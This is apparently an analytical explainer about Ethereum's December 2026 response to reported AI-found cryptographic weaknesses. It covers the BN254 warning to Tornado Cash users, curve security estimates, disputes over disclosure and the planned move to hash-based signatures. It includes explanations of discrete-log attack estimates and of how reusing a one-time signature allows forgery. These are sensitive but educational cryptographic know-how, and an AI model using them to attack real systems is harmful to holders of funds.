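On the same day as Drake's remarks, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

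On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, but they did not name the cryptography affected. Drake and Sanso issued their warning about BN254 the next day.

### Whom the warning affected

Drake and Sanso published the warning as a security advisory, according to 채's Korean news report *이더리움재단 “BN254 안전하지 않다”…L1은 무사한데 토네이도 캐시 이용자엔 인출 권고* (2026). Their most urgent advice was for users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service on Ethereum. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that they urged these users to withdraw calmly. EconoTimes' *Tornado Cash Users Move Ether After BN254 Security Warning* (2026) reports that users should begin withdrawing in the weeks ahead.

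Tornado Cash depends on BN254 for every withdrawal. A user deposits a fixed amount of ether into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. To withdraw, the user supplies a SNARK showing that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which. If someone could forge these proofs, they could withdraw other people's money, and anyone who had not yet withdrawn when the pool ran out would lose their deposit.

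Nobody can repair Tornado Cash's contracts, because its developers gave up the power to change them in 2020. Users can only move their money out, perhaps into a redesigned service. In *Ethereum Foundation Warns Tornado Cash Users Over BN254 Risk*, a machine-written article that an editor reviewed, Brooks (2026) also says the contracts can't be patched.

The researchers also named applications whose developers should review their use of the curve. Chae's report lists RAILGUN and Privacy Pools, two other privacy services. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026) adds rollups and bridges that use BN254. This summary is also machine-written, but the addition is plausible because some rollups check their proofs on this curve. Operators of rollups and bridges can often replace the contract that checks proofs, so their users may not have to move anything. But a large rollup can hold far more money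 than Tornado Cash.

The warning did not cover ordinary wallets or Ethereum's base network, because wallets use the secp256k1 curve and validators use BLS12-381. Every client must still perform BN254 calculations when a smart contract requires them, as Sanso described in his account of the Besu bug, but the network does not use those calculations to decide who owns ether or which blocks are final.

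Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak, urges Tornado Cash users*, puts this more strongly, reporting that the foundation said the blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. It is more careful to say that they were outside the warning. A problem with BN254 does not affect the other two curves, but those curves could still have problems of their own.

### The money at stake

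Tornado Cash's four ether pools held about $444 million, according to figures from The Block that CoinLab cites. Brooks reports that more than 5,000 ether, worth roughly $7.4 million, left the largest pools within hours of the warning, although no theft was confirmed. By the evening of 7 December, withdrawals had passed $28 million, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, cited in *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning* (Harrison, 2026). "BN256" is another name for BN254.

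That was about 6% of the total after a day and a half, a modest start but consistent with advice to leave over several weeks.

Withdrawing slowly helps users avoid mistakes and scams, and it can also protect their privacy. If a person deposited 100 ether thirty times and thirty withdrawals of 100 ether follow within an hour of the warning, an observer can guess that they belong to the same person. But waiting only makes sense if an attack is not imminent, so the advice to take weeks suggests that Drake and Sanso did not expect one within days.

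### Why BN254 was already the weakest curve

SNARK checks need an operation called a pairing, which ordinary signatures do not use. A pairing takes two points on the curve and produces a number in a finite field. Suppose a checker receives the points 3G, 5G and 15G but does not know the multipliers. Pairing 3G with 5G gives the same result as pairing 15G with G, because 3 × 5 = 15 × 1. The checker can therefore confirm that the third multiplier is the product of the first two. (In practice the points come from two related groups, but the principle is the same.) Checking a SNARK on BN254 amounts to a few tests of this kind.

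But the pairing also lets an attacker translate the discrete logarithm problem on the curve into one in the finite field. Both problems have the same answer, so the curve is only as secure as the easier of the two. Cryptographers therefore have to make the field large enough that the translation does not help an attacker.

The pairing on BN254 produces numbers of 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits. That looked sufficient when cryptographers chose the curve because it is close to the 3,072 bits that ordinary finite-field cryptography needs for 128-bit security. The comparison is valid only if all fields of the same size are equally hard to attack.

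In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster method for computing discrete logarithms in fields of the type that BN254 uses. Later that year, Alfred Menezes, Palash Sarkar and Shashank Singh estimated the security of curves like BN254 at about 110 bits. Barbulescu and Sylvain Duquesne lowered the estimate to about 100 bits in 2017. Going from 128 bits to 100 cuts the work needed for an attack by a factor of about 270 million.

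These estimates are uncertain because nobody has run the method on numbers anywhere near 3,048 bits long. Researchers extrapolate from much smaller computations, and different reasonable assumptions give answers several bits apart. All of the estimates still put BN254 well below 128 bits of security. Ethereum's developers gave an even lower estimate of 80 bits in their 2020 proposal to support BLS12-381 in smart contracts, but they did not show how they reached that number.

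| Curve | Main use on Ethereum | Size of the pairing's output | Estimated security before December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 | Account signatures | No usable pairing | About 128 bits |
| BLS12-381 | Validator signatures and KZG commitments | 4,572 bits | About 117 to 126 bits |
| BN254 | SNARK checks in applications | 3,048 bits | About 100 to 110 bits in research papers, 80 in Ethereum's 2020 proposal |

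The curve behind ECDSA, secp256k1, avoids this weakness because a pairing on it would produce numbers too long for any computer to store. An attacker therefore gains nothing by translating its discrete logarithm problem into a finite field. A new method for solving that problem in finite fields could weaken BN254 without affecting ordinary accounts.

BLS12-381 has a pairing, which validators need to check merged signatures, but its designers knew about the 2016 result. Sean Bowe proposed the curve in 2017 for the cryptocurrency Zcash, whose earlier curve had the same weakness as BN254. The larger field restores most of the lost security, though estimates for BLS12-381 still fall slightly below the roughly 128 bits expected based on direct attacks on the curve alone.

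Zcash moved its new transactions to BLS12-381 in 2018. Ethereum had added support for BN254 only a year earlier, when the lower estimates of its security were already public. Developers who wanted affordable SNARKs on Ethereum had no alternative until 2025. Even at 100 bits of security, the curve seemed adequate for most purposes, and more applications came to depend on it.

### The dispute over a practical attack

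Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, disputed the warning. According to Brooks, he said the public evidence did not establish a practical attack and might understate how much memory such an attack would need.

Guillemet's point about memory is serious because bits of security don't measure how much data a computer has to store and move between steps. Some computations need so much memory, spread across so many machines, that they are far harder in practice than the number of steps suggests. An estimate that ignores memory can therefore understate a curve's security.

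On 2 December, Drake had said that an attack requiring 100 bits of work would be beyond any state. Research papers from 2016 and 2017 put BN254 at about that level or slightly above it. If he still accepted those figures, he had no obvious reason to send Tornado Cash users away within weeks. He and Sanso probably believed the true figure was lower or might soon fall.

They could have reached that view from public information. Ethereum's estimate of 80 bits is at the level where Drake thought a state might succeed, and the NSA had just listed pairing-based cryptography among the systems that operators should find and replace. They could also have heard something in private. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, presents Ethereum's response as a reaction to the news that the AI companies would not release the details of their discovery. The timing fits, but it does not show that the discovery concerns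 BN254.

Nine Bitcoin developers were in a similar position. On 3 December they said that they knew of no concrete attack and had no nonpublic information. Their statement is little help in judging BN254, because Bitcoin's signatures use a different curve, secp256k1, but it does show that at least some specialists outside the AI companies knew only what was public.

The advice to Tornado Cash users is easy to defend even without new information. US federal standards have generally required at least 112 bits of security since 2014, and BN254 has probably been below that for a decade. Users who withdraw pay a transaction fee and may lose some privacy, but if they stay and the researchers are right, they could lose their whole deposit. Nobody can patch the Tornado Cash contracts if an attack appears, whereas rollup operators who can change their contracts have more time to examine the evidence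 before acting.

None of this shows that anyone can break BN254 today. The public evidence does support calling the curve "insecure" if the word means that it no longer has an acceptable margin of safety. Guillemet was asking whether an attack is practical, which is harder to establish, and the public evidence favors his side of that argument.

### What the researchers may have held back

The foundation has not said publicly whether Drake and Sanso knew of a better attack than the published ones, or why they would have withheld it. Four days earlier, Drake had given a general reason for withholding an attack method. He thought a serious disclosure could establish that a break was possible without revealing the method. He also thought downloadable AI models were about nine months behind the strongest unreleased ones. If so, networks would have some time to replace their cryptography before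 attackers could use public models to rediscover the method.

This approach would suit an attack that only a leading AI model could find. It works less well for BN254 because telling everyone that the curve is insecure gives attackers a target. The nine months would also start when a leading model first found the attack, which may have been well before the warning. When that period ends, Tornado Cash's contracts will still hold any money people have left in them. The strategy therefore depends on users acting on a warning whose basis they cannot check, which is why Buterin has asked AI companies to say which cryptography is at risk.

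Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a well-founded warning from an overcautious one. Users can reasonably give this one some weight, because Sanso has studied Ethereum's use of the curve in detail and a foundation that supports the network would not lightly call part of its cryptography insecure. But if the researchers relied only on the old estimates and the week's news, they knew little more than Guillemet did.

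### AI's part in the warning

In their summaries of the warning, Abrams, Basis Desk and EconoTimes attribute the danger to BN254 to classical attackers or today's computers, and none of them mentions AI finding a weakness in the curve. Harrison mentions rapid AI-powered advances in cryptography, but as the cause of a fall in cryptocurrency prices.

The best-documented weakness of the curve was discovered without modern AI. Kim and Barbulescu published their method six years before ChatGPT was released. In 2017, a careful engineer could have advised against using BN254 for new applications, and Zcash's developers in effect reached that conclusion.

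AI more plausibly explains the timing. Drake had been warning about AI and cryptanalysis since October, and he and Sanso spoke up the day after two AI companies confirmed they had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography in use. If AI can improve attacks quickly, a curve that has already lost 20 or 30 bits of security is the obvious one to worry about first, and researchers might reasonably abandon it before anyone has a working attack.

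In that case, AI changed how much safety margin the researchers wanted, but the measured strength of BN254 did not change. If the companies' discovery turns out to affect pairing curves, AI's role was much more direct. The warning fits either explanation, so it cannot by itself confirm the foundation's November argument.

### Buterin on the validators' curve

Vitalik Buterin went further than the foundation on the same day. He wrote that BLS12-381, the curve validators use, was now "maybe within nation-state reach" and that people could no longer comfortably rely on it, according to Halvorsen.

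Taken at face value, this is more alarming than the news about BN254. Drake had suggested that a state might manage an attack at 80 bits, and the published estimates for BLS12-381 are about 40 bits higher, a gap that only a major advance could close. A failure of BLS12-381 would also have worse consequences, because an attacker who could sign for enough validators could interfere with the network itself, while a failure of BN254 would hurt particular applications.

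Buterin's evidence was weak, however. He qualified the claim with "maybe", cited "whisper networks" (informal channels among people who may have inside knowledge), and acknowledged that the information was unverified. Well-connected people can spread such rumours after all hearing them from the same source. His remark is good evidence that one of Ethereum's most influential figures has lost confidence in the curve, but it is little evidence of how hard the curve is to break.

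Buterin's comments also complicate the reassurance that the base network was unaffected. Drake and Sanso's warning concerned BN254, which the network's own security does not depend on. Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, was no longer comfortable with the curve that its validators use to secure the network.

Validators also have fewer options than Tornado Cash's users. A depositor can withdraw today, but a validator has to sign with BLS as long as the protocol requires it, and a new key on the same curve would be no stronger. Only a hard fork can give validators a different signature scheme. Buterin said work on a post-quantum replacement for this part of Ethereum had sped up, but he gave no date (Maldonado, 2026, *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*).

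## Does AI rather than quantum hardware set the deadline?

The Ethereum Foundation ranks AI above quantum hardware as a reason to hurry. That ranking is easy to defend for 2027 and most of 2028, because no quantum computer is likely to be large enough to break Ethereum's cryptography by then, so even a small chance of a mathematical attack is the bigger risk. But the AI argument doesn't imply a particular date. It gives Ethereum a reason to finish sooner than a quantum forecast alone would require, and how much sooner depends on the probability of a mathematical attack, which nobody knows how to measure.

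### The argument in five premises

Basis Desk's summary of Wedderburn's post gives evidence about AI and a conclusion about priorities, but leaves out most of the steps between them. The argument seems to depend on five premises.

1. A quantum attack needs a machine that nobody has built. (Stated: the Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team does not expect one soon.)
2. A mathematical attack would run on computers that already exist. (Stated by Drake rather than in the reported post.)
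3. Such an attack could come without warning, and whoever found it could keep it secret. (Reconstructed.)
4. AI raises the chance that someone will find such an attack in any given year. (Partly reconstructed: the post cites AI's progress in mathematics, but Basis Desk reports nothing about yearly chances.)
5. Replacing Ethereum's cryptography takes years. (Stated by the post-quantum team.)

The conclusion is that the date on which Ethereum finishes its migration already matters, however far off quantum computers are.

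Drake has come closest to saying when the danger might arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026), he said that if AI improves mathematical analysis, a new way to attack Bitcoin and Ethereum with ordinary computers might appear in 2027 or 2028. That is before the foundation's deadline of December 2029, so if Drake is right, a migration that finishes on schedule could still be too late.

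The events of December support the premise about secrecy. Anthropic reportedly knew of a weakness by October, but the public did not hear of it until December. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported their findings to the US government promptly, but they will not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". A thief or a hostile intelligence agency would have no reason to report anything. Quantum researchers also keep secrets, and Google kept a tenfold improvement to itself for most of a year. But anyone who learns of a better quantum algorithm still has to build a quantum computer to run it.

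The five premises omit the necessary assumption that AI-assisted mathematics is less likely to break the new cryptography than the old. If that assumption is false, Ethereum could spend three years moving from one vulnerable system to another.

### Mosca's inequality

Security planners often use a rule from Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. Let x be the number of years that data must stay safe, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old cryptography. The data is at risk if x + y > z.

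Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, and the hospital starts a five-year replacement of its encryption in 2026. The last record it encrypts the old way, in 2031, must stay secret until 2051. If a quantum computer can break the old encryption in 2040, anyone who copied the records earlier can then read them. The hospital therefore already has a problem in 2026, because five years of migration plus 20 years of secrecy is longer than the 14 years until 2040. The NSA warns that adversaries are now collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

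Signatures are different because a later break does not undo payments already made. For signatures x is therefore zero, and there is a problem if the migration takes longer than the time left until a break (y > z). The foundation's own planning figures narrowly avoid this problem. It expects the migration to take three years, until December 2029, and assumes that a quantum computer could break the curves as early as 2030.

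The migration time, y, ends when people have moved their money, which may be long after developers have released the new software. It never ends for an owner who doesn't move theirs. The time to a break, z, ends when an attacker has the method, which may be before the public learns of it.

For private payments, x is still positive, because some privacy tools on Ethereum put encrypted information in the public ledger, where anyone can copy it now and decrypt it if the encryption is later broken. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, argues that protecting this information is more urgent than replacing signatures, because it can't be made secret again once exposed. A hard fork could repair at least some of the damage from forged signatures by reversing thefts and moving accounts to new keys.

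Ethereum has done something similar once. In 2016 most of the network adopted a hard fork that returned about 3.6 million ether taken from The DAO, an investment fund. A minority objected and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. A repair would be much harder if the curves were broken. Everyone could see which ether had left The DAO, but a thief with a private key produces the same signatures as the owner, so developers would struggle to separate thefts from ordinary payments.

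### A worked example

Nobody knows whether or when a mathematical attack will appear, so it makes more sense to work with probabilities than to treat z as a known number, as Mosca's rule does.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a 5% chance that someone finds a practical classical attack on Ethereum's curves. The chance of getting through one year safely is 95%. The chance of getting through both 2027 and 2028 is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance of getting through 2029 as well is about 86%. A break therefore has about a 10% chance of happening before the end of 2028 and a 14% chance before the end of 2029. (Adding 5% three times gives 15%, which is slightly too high because the later years matter only if the curves have survived the earlier ones.)

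Drake has proposed finishing in December 2028, a year before the foundation's deadline. On this assumption, his schedule would avoid about 4.5 percentage points of risk. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumed yearly chance of a break | Chance by end of 2028 | Chance by end of 2029 | Added by the extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 points |
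| 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 36.0% | 48.8% | 12.8 points |

If the only threat were a quantum computer that could not arrive before 2030, both schedules would be equally safe, and Ethereum could spend the extra year testing its new code.

A forecast with an earliest date gives developers a deadline, because they lose nothing by finishing the day before. With a steady yearly chance of a break, no date is completely safe, and each month of delay adds about as much risk as the month before. So AI can't set a deadline the way a quantum forecast can. Developers instead have to weigh the risk added by delay against the benefits of going slower.

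The yearly chance would probably rise as AI improves. If it were 2% in 2027, 5% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, the total chance by the end of 2029 would be about 16%, with more than half of that coming from the last year. A rising risk makes Drake's earlier date more valuable.

The forecasts that Buterin cited in 2025 put the chance of a quantum break by the end of 2030 at about 20%. That averages about 4% a year, close to the illustrative figure for AI, but most of the risk must fall in 2029 and 2030 because even IonQ's ambitious plan includes no large enough machine before 2028. AI is therefore the more urgent threat for the next two years on almost any assumption, but quantum hardware could overtake it by the end of the decade.

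### Nobody has a practical attack

The simplest objection is that nobody has publicly broken the main curves. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) read the companies' joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent.

The foundation can accept all of this, because its argument is about what might happen before it finishes a migration that takes years. If Ethereum waited for a working attack, it would have to migrate in weeks.

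A partial attack is a more serious problem for the foundation's argument, because it might be easier to remedy. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026) reported Buterin's view that AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely. He expected some systems might instead need longer keys and stronger settings, which would slow them somewhat. Valsorda similarly thinks RSA and P-384, a larger elliptic curve, might be adequate, but only as a stopgap.

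If an attack reduced a 256-bit curve from 128 bits of security to 100, a 384-bit curve might restore the margin. But it would be a poor solution for Ethereum, because every account would have to move to a new key, which is much of the work of a migration, and a quantum computer would later force everyone to move again. Longer keys make more sense for a company that can update its own servers in an afternoon.

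### Proving theorems is not breaking codes

When Wedderburn's post appeared in November, probably the best objection to it was that the foundation's main mathematical example was a proof that gives nobody a way to attack cryptography. An AI system that excels at one kind of problem may fail at another.

The objection has been weaker since December, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported findings in cryptanalysis itself, so nobody has to infer the models' ability to do it from theorems in number theory. The companies have not said how much of the work the models did, but both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This suggests they think the models could give real help.

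AI's success has also been uneven. Valsorda argues that Anthropic's lattice result, which he calls completely theoretical, should if anything increase confidence in the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because it shows that AI companies have been examining those standards and found nothing stronger. The same kind of search apparently found a more serious result against other cryptography.

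Drake is less reassured when an attack is only theoretical. EconoTimes reported his interpretation on 2 December: cryptanalysts have historically reduced an attack's fixed overhead after first discovering it, so an impractical result can still damage confidence in a standard. He thought that publishing the lattice result earlier might have changed which schemes survived NIST's selection process. Both men have a point, because a failed search is good evidence of what the models used in it can find, but weaker evidence of what next year's models will find.

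### Quantum estimates are falling too

The estimated size of the quantum computer needed for an attack has fallen steeply since 2023. A critic could reasonably argue that quantum computing is advancing as fast as AI-assisted mathematics, and that outsiders can measure its progress.

The two risks are also connected, because AI agents have helped design smaller quantum circuits. A breakthrough in circuit design would count as a quantum threat in most forecasts, even if AI had done much of the work.

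All this weakens the foundation's case for ranking AI ahead of quantum hardware, but strengthens the case for migrating. Hash-based signatures are meant to resist both threats, so Ethereum's developers would do mostly the same work whichever came first. The ranking affects the timetable more, because someone who feared only quantum computers could plan to finish in late 2029, while someone who also feared AI would want to finish as soon as the new code was safe to use.

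### The yearly probability is a guess

Nobody can derive the 5% figure from past events, because AI systems this strong have existed for only a few months. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a crude starting point. If all we know is that something has not happened in n years, the rule puts the chance that it happens next year at 1 in n + 2. Elliptic curves have gone 41 years without a public break, so the rule gives 1 in 43, or about 2.3%.

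The rule doesn't account for what specialists know about the curves, which should probably lower the figure, or for what changed in 2026, which should raise it. It suggests that a yearly chance of a few percent isn't absurd, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 5%.

Developers may not need to know the difference. In late November ether traded at about $1,715, so all ether was worth roughly $200 billion. If a break destroyed only a tenth of that value, a 1% chance of one would mean an expected loss of $200 million, ten times what the foundation is spending to verify critical code.

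However, this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution, because even a tiny chance of a huge loss can produce a large expected loss. Rushing is risky too, since a bug in new signature code could also destroy a tenth of ether's value. If the yearly chance of a break is 5%, finishing a year early is worthwhile only if rushing adds less than 4.5 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad failure. If the yearly chance is 1%, the limit is below one point. The reports of the foundation's argument don't estimate either risk, so outsiders can't check whether its timetable balances the two well.

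### Do outsiders agree?

Most outside specialists and institutions that have spoken publicly want organisations to replace their cryptography faster, but few of them rank AI above quantum hardware.

On 2 December eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the US government's call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. The companies gave no reason of their own in their short statement, which appears in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The NSA's explanation was that the AI companies' discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented a significant threat. It did not say whether AI or quantum computing mattered more.

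Matthew Prince of Cloudflare came closer to the foundation's position. In a post that Tsai quotes, he suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name than "post-quantum" for the new standards. Cloudflare had received a private briefing, so he may have had good grounds, but outsiders can't assess them.

Valsorda reached a similar view from public information. He argues that the AI companies must have found an attack that runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if hardware had also made great progress, and the NSA mentioned no such progress. He also thinks signatures need replacing now. Until recently, engineers at most companies put encryption first, because eavesdroppers can store encrypted data and decrypt it later, and left signatures for later because they can't be forged retroactively. The change is especially relevant to Ethereum,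 which uses elliptic curves mainly to sign and prove things.

Hurst doubts that the NSA's wording reveals a new attack on 256-bit curves. He notes that the agency was addressing operators of military and intelligence systems, who may have to keep equipment running for decades, so it had reason to sound urgent anyway. But he and Valsorda give much the same practical advice. Hurst writes that "we don't need to settle that to know what to do", and wants organisations to move faster and be able to change algorithms again without an outage. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, also treats the ability to switch as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

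Anthropic and OpenAI's new deadline may be better evidence on this question than any statement. The two companies now intend to finish their own migrations in the first half of 2027, and no published plan would produce a quantum computer able to break elliptic curves by then. The fear that someone is storing encrypted data could justify hurrying, but it is years old and doesn't explain a sudden change. The most likely explanation is the weaknesses the companies found, which would mean that mathematics rather than quantum hardware determined the schedule for at least two organisations. Unlike Ethereum, neither company has to persuade thousands of independent operators to install new software.

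Bitcoin's developers have been more reserved, although Bitcoin's signatures use the same curve as Ethereum's accounts. Nine of them said they knew of no concrete attack. That doesn't contradict the foundation, which hasn't claimed to know of an attack on that curve, but it isn't an endorsement of the foundation's ranking either.

Some Bitcoin holders may already be taking precautions. Hours after the US warning, four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoin to more secure addresses, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Drake had suggested that holders of more than about 50 bitcoin could protect themselves by moving to a new address. The matching amounts may be a coincidence, because 50 bitcoin was the standard reward for creating a block in Bitcoin's early years. CoinDesk connected the moves with fears of quantum computers, although AI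 did at least as much to prompt that day's warning.

Standards bodies have said little about how AI changes the risk. NIST published a statement on the recent research on 3 December. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises the agency for what it left out. NIST's draft timetable, which sets a 2035 cut-off, predates the discoveries.

### Should the companies say what is at risk?

Buterin has demanded that AI companies say which cryptography is at risk, according to a headline on Observatorio Blockchain, the Spanish site that published Maldonado's report on the validators' curve.

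Even a one-word answer about which cryptography the weakness affects would help Ethereum. If it affected only RSA, Ethereum's four uses of elliptic curves would be safe from it. A weakness in curves with pairings would make validators, rollup data and SNARK checks the most urgent, and ordinary accounts could wait. A weakness in all 256-bit curves would make accounts the most urgent, because they hold people's money directly. Developers who don't know which case applies have to treat everything as urgent, with a limited number of people to do the work.

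Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Those standards include SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built from hash functions, so this is mildly good news for Ethereum's choice of replacement.

There is a good case for saying no more. A mathematician who attacks a curve normally doesn't know whether it has a weakness to find. If a company named the curve, rivals would know there was one and could point their own models at it. Similarly, an outside researcher largely reconstructed Google's quantum circuits within about two months of hearing that they existed. Defenders at a bank might make good use of two months, but Ethereum could not replace its signatures in that time.

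Drake proposes a compromise in which the discoverer proves that a break is possible but hides the method. If the attack is practical, the discoverer could simply publish the private key for a public key that somebody else had chosen. A partial weakness is harder to demonstrate, because nobody can run an attack that still takes 2^100 steps. The companies might then need something like the cryptographic proof that Google published for its circuits. Either demonstration would help attackers a little, but it would also let developers judge the danger for themselves.

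Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He thinks NIST should be the government's public voice rather than the NSA, which also breaks codes. He argues that people panic without solid information, and that panic makes a major upgrade more expensive. Withdrawals from Tornado Cash lend his argument some support, since depositors had to decide what to do without knowing whether the public estimates for BN254 were out of date.

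He also argues that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which US agencies decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for their own use, does not weigh secrecy and public safety evenly. The process also seems poorly suited to mathematical weaknesses. When an agency discloses a software bug, the vendor can fix it and the danger mostly passes. An elliptic curve can't be patched, so disclosure starts a race between people replacing it and people learning to attack it.

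### Limits on AI research into cryptography

The US government may also restrict the research itself. Observatorio Blockchain reported that the NSA was studying limits on AI-assisted work in cryptography. Soghoian, citing a Reuters report of 6 December, says the agency has already imposed a shutdown on the AI companies and proposed rules for future research. Other accounts say the current pause followed a government request, so it is unclear how much choice the companies had.

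The officials' fear of theft is understandable, and Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

Soghoian thinks telling AI companies to stop is unwise and won't work. The two companies' joint statement cites a similar argument from the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies add that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. If the best-equipped researchers stop trying, the fact that a curve remains unbroken in 2028 will be weaker evidence that it is secure.

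A pause could help or hurt Ethereum. It might lower the yearly chance of a break, since three of the strongest research groups would stop looking for one. But those groups are also the most likely to report what they find. If the pause outlasted the nine-month lead that Drake gives the strongest models, other people could catch up, and a larger share of any remaining attacks would then come from people who don't intend to warn anyone.

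## Why is Ethereum moving to hash functions?

Hash functions have little of the algebraic structure that worries the Ethereum Foundation in both elliptic curves and lattices. Lattice-based signatures are smaller than hash-based ones, and some already have NIST standards, but the concern about AI makes avoiding them easier to justify. That concern therefore affects which cryptography Ethereum adopts as well as when it migrates.

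The foundation favoured hash functions before it mentioned AI. In August 2026 its researchers gave up Poseidon, a hash function they had spent years preparing, and in November they recommended the older Keccak-256 instead.

### A signature that works once

The simplest hash-based signature can safely sign only one message. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*, by Coratger, Wambsgans and colleagues, describes the version planned for Ethereum's validators, and the following example uses its numbers.

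The signer picks four secret random numbers and hashes each one three times in a row. This produces four chains, each running from position 0 (the secret) to position 3 (the end). The four end values are the public key.

To sign a message, the signer hashes it together with a fresh random number and converts the result into four numbers from 0 to 3, which must add up to 9. If they don't, the signer tries another random number, and about one try in 13 succeeds. If the four numbers are 2, 3, 3 and 1, the signer reveals the value at position 2 of the first chain, position 3 of the second and third, and position 1 of the fourth. The checker hashes the first value once more and the fourth value twice more, then confirms that all four match the public key.

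A forger can also hash forwards, so moving the first chain from 2 to 3 is easy, but the numbers would then add up to 10. To get back to 9, the forger would have to move another chain backwards, which means reversing the hash function. Every other set of numbers that adds up to 9 requires at least one backward step.

This protection fails if the signer uses the same chains twice. After a second signature for 3, 3, 1, 2, an attacker would know the first chain from position 2 onwards and the third from position 1 onwards. The attacker could then sign any message whose numbers are 2, 3, 2, 2.

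The planned scheme uses 46 chains, each with a position from 0 to 7, and the positions must add up to 200. Random positions would add up to 161 on average. The designers chose a higher total so that the checker computes 122 hashes instead of 161.

### One public key for many signatures

A validator votes for years and needs a new one-time key for each vote. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets the validator publish a single public key for all those keys.

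Suppose a validator has four one-time public keys, A, B, C and D. Software hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which becomes the validator's permanent public key.

When the validator signs with C, the signature includes D and AB. The checker works out C by following the chains to their ends, hashes it with D to get CD, and hashes CD with AB. If the result matches the root, C is one of the validator's keys. Doubling the number of one-time keys adds only one hash to each signature.

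This design is called XMSS, and Ethereum's version is leanXMSS. Its tree has 32 levels and about 4.3 billion one-time keys, enough for more than 1,600 years at one key per 12-second slot. A validator doesn't have to store them all, because software can regenerate every secret from a 32-byte seed and needs only a few megabytes of other data.

XMSS suits validators because they vote on a strict timetable, so the time of a vote determines which key to use. But some operators have accidentally run the same validator on two machines, which can produce two different votes for the same slot. Operators already face a penalty for contradictory votes. With leanXMSS, the two signatures could also let an attacker forge more votes for that slot.

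### Validators lose BLS merging

A leanXMSS public key takes 52 bytes, four more than a BLS key. The signature grows from 96 bytes to 3,112 with 64 chains, but it would be about 2,500 bytes with the 46 chains that Coratger and colleagues specify elsewhere. Their design used Poseidon, so the sizes may change with Keccak.

Larger signatures would be manageable if software could still merge them. To make a BLS signature, a validator derives a point from the message and multiplies it by its private key, x. If a second validator signs the same message with private key y, adding the two signatures gives the same point multiplied by x + y. Adding their public keys gives the public key for x + y, so a single check covers both votes. This works for any number of validators.

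Hash-based signatures can't be merged directly in this way, because they lack the necessary structure. That same lack of structure makes hashes hard to attack. The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team says that BLS merging has no post-quantum equivalent. Merging is the hardest part of BLS to replace, because it affects whether people can still run validators at home.

A million validators would produce about 3.1 gigabytes of signatures each time they all voted. Coratger and colleagues treat this as the load for a single 12-second slot, but each validator currently votes once every 32 slots. At that rate, the signatures would still total about 97 megabytes per slot.

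The foundation's answer is leanVM, software that produces a SNARK showing that someone has checked a batch of signatures. Different computers check signatures from different groups of validators and make a proof for each group. They then combine the proofs in pairs until one remains. A list with one bit per validator accompanies the final proof, because the network needs to know who voted in order to pay rewards and impose penalties.

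In tests on a fast consumer processor, leanVM handled about 1,000 signatures a second and combined two proofs in under a second. One such computer would need about half a minute for a slot's 31,000 votes, so several would have to share the work. The final proof was between 128 and 350 KiB. That is at least 1,300 times the size of a merged BLS signature but, according to *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, 250 times smaller than the separate hash-based signatures it replaces.

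BLS signatures also help Ethereum choose validators at random. Each key has exactly one valid BLS signature for a given message, so a validator can't try several and submit the one that gives a favourable result. A leanXMSS signer can produce many valid signatures by changing the random number used in signing. The network will therefore need another source of randomness, and developers have discussed one in "RANDAO Breaks at L*" on the Ethereum Research forum.

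### Account signatures

Ordinary users can't rely on a timetable to avoid reusing a key. Someone who restores a wallet from an old backup, or uses the same account on a phone and a laptop, could easily sign twice with the same one-time key.

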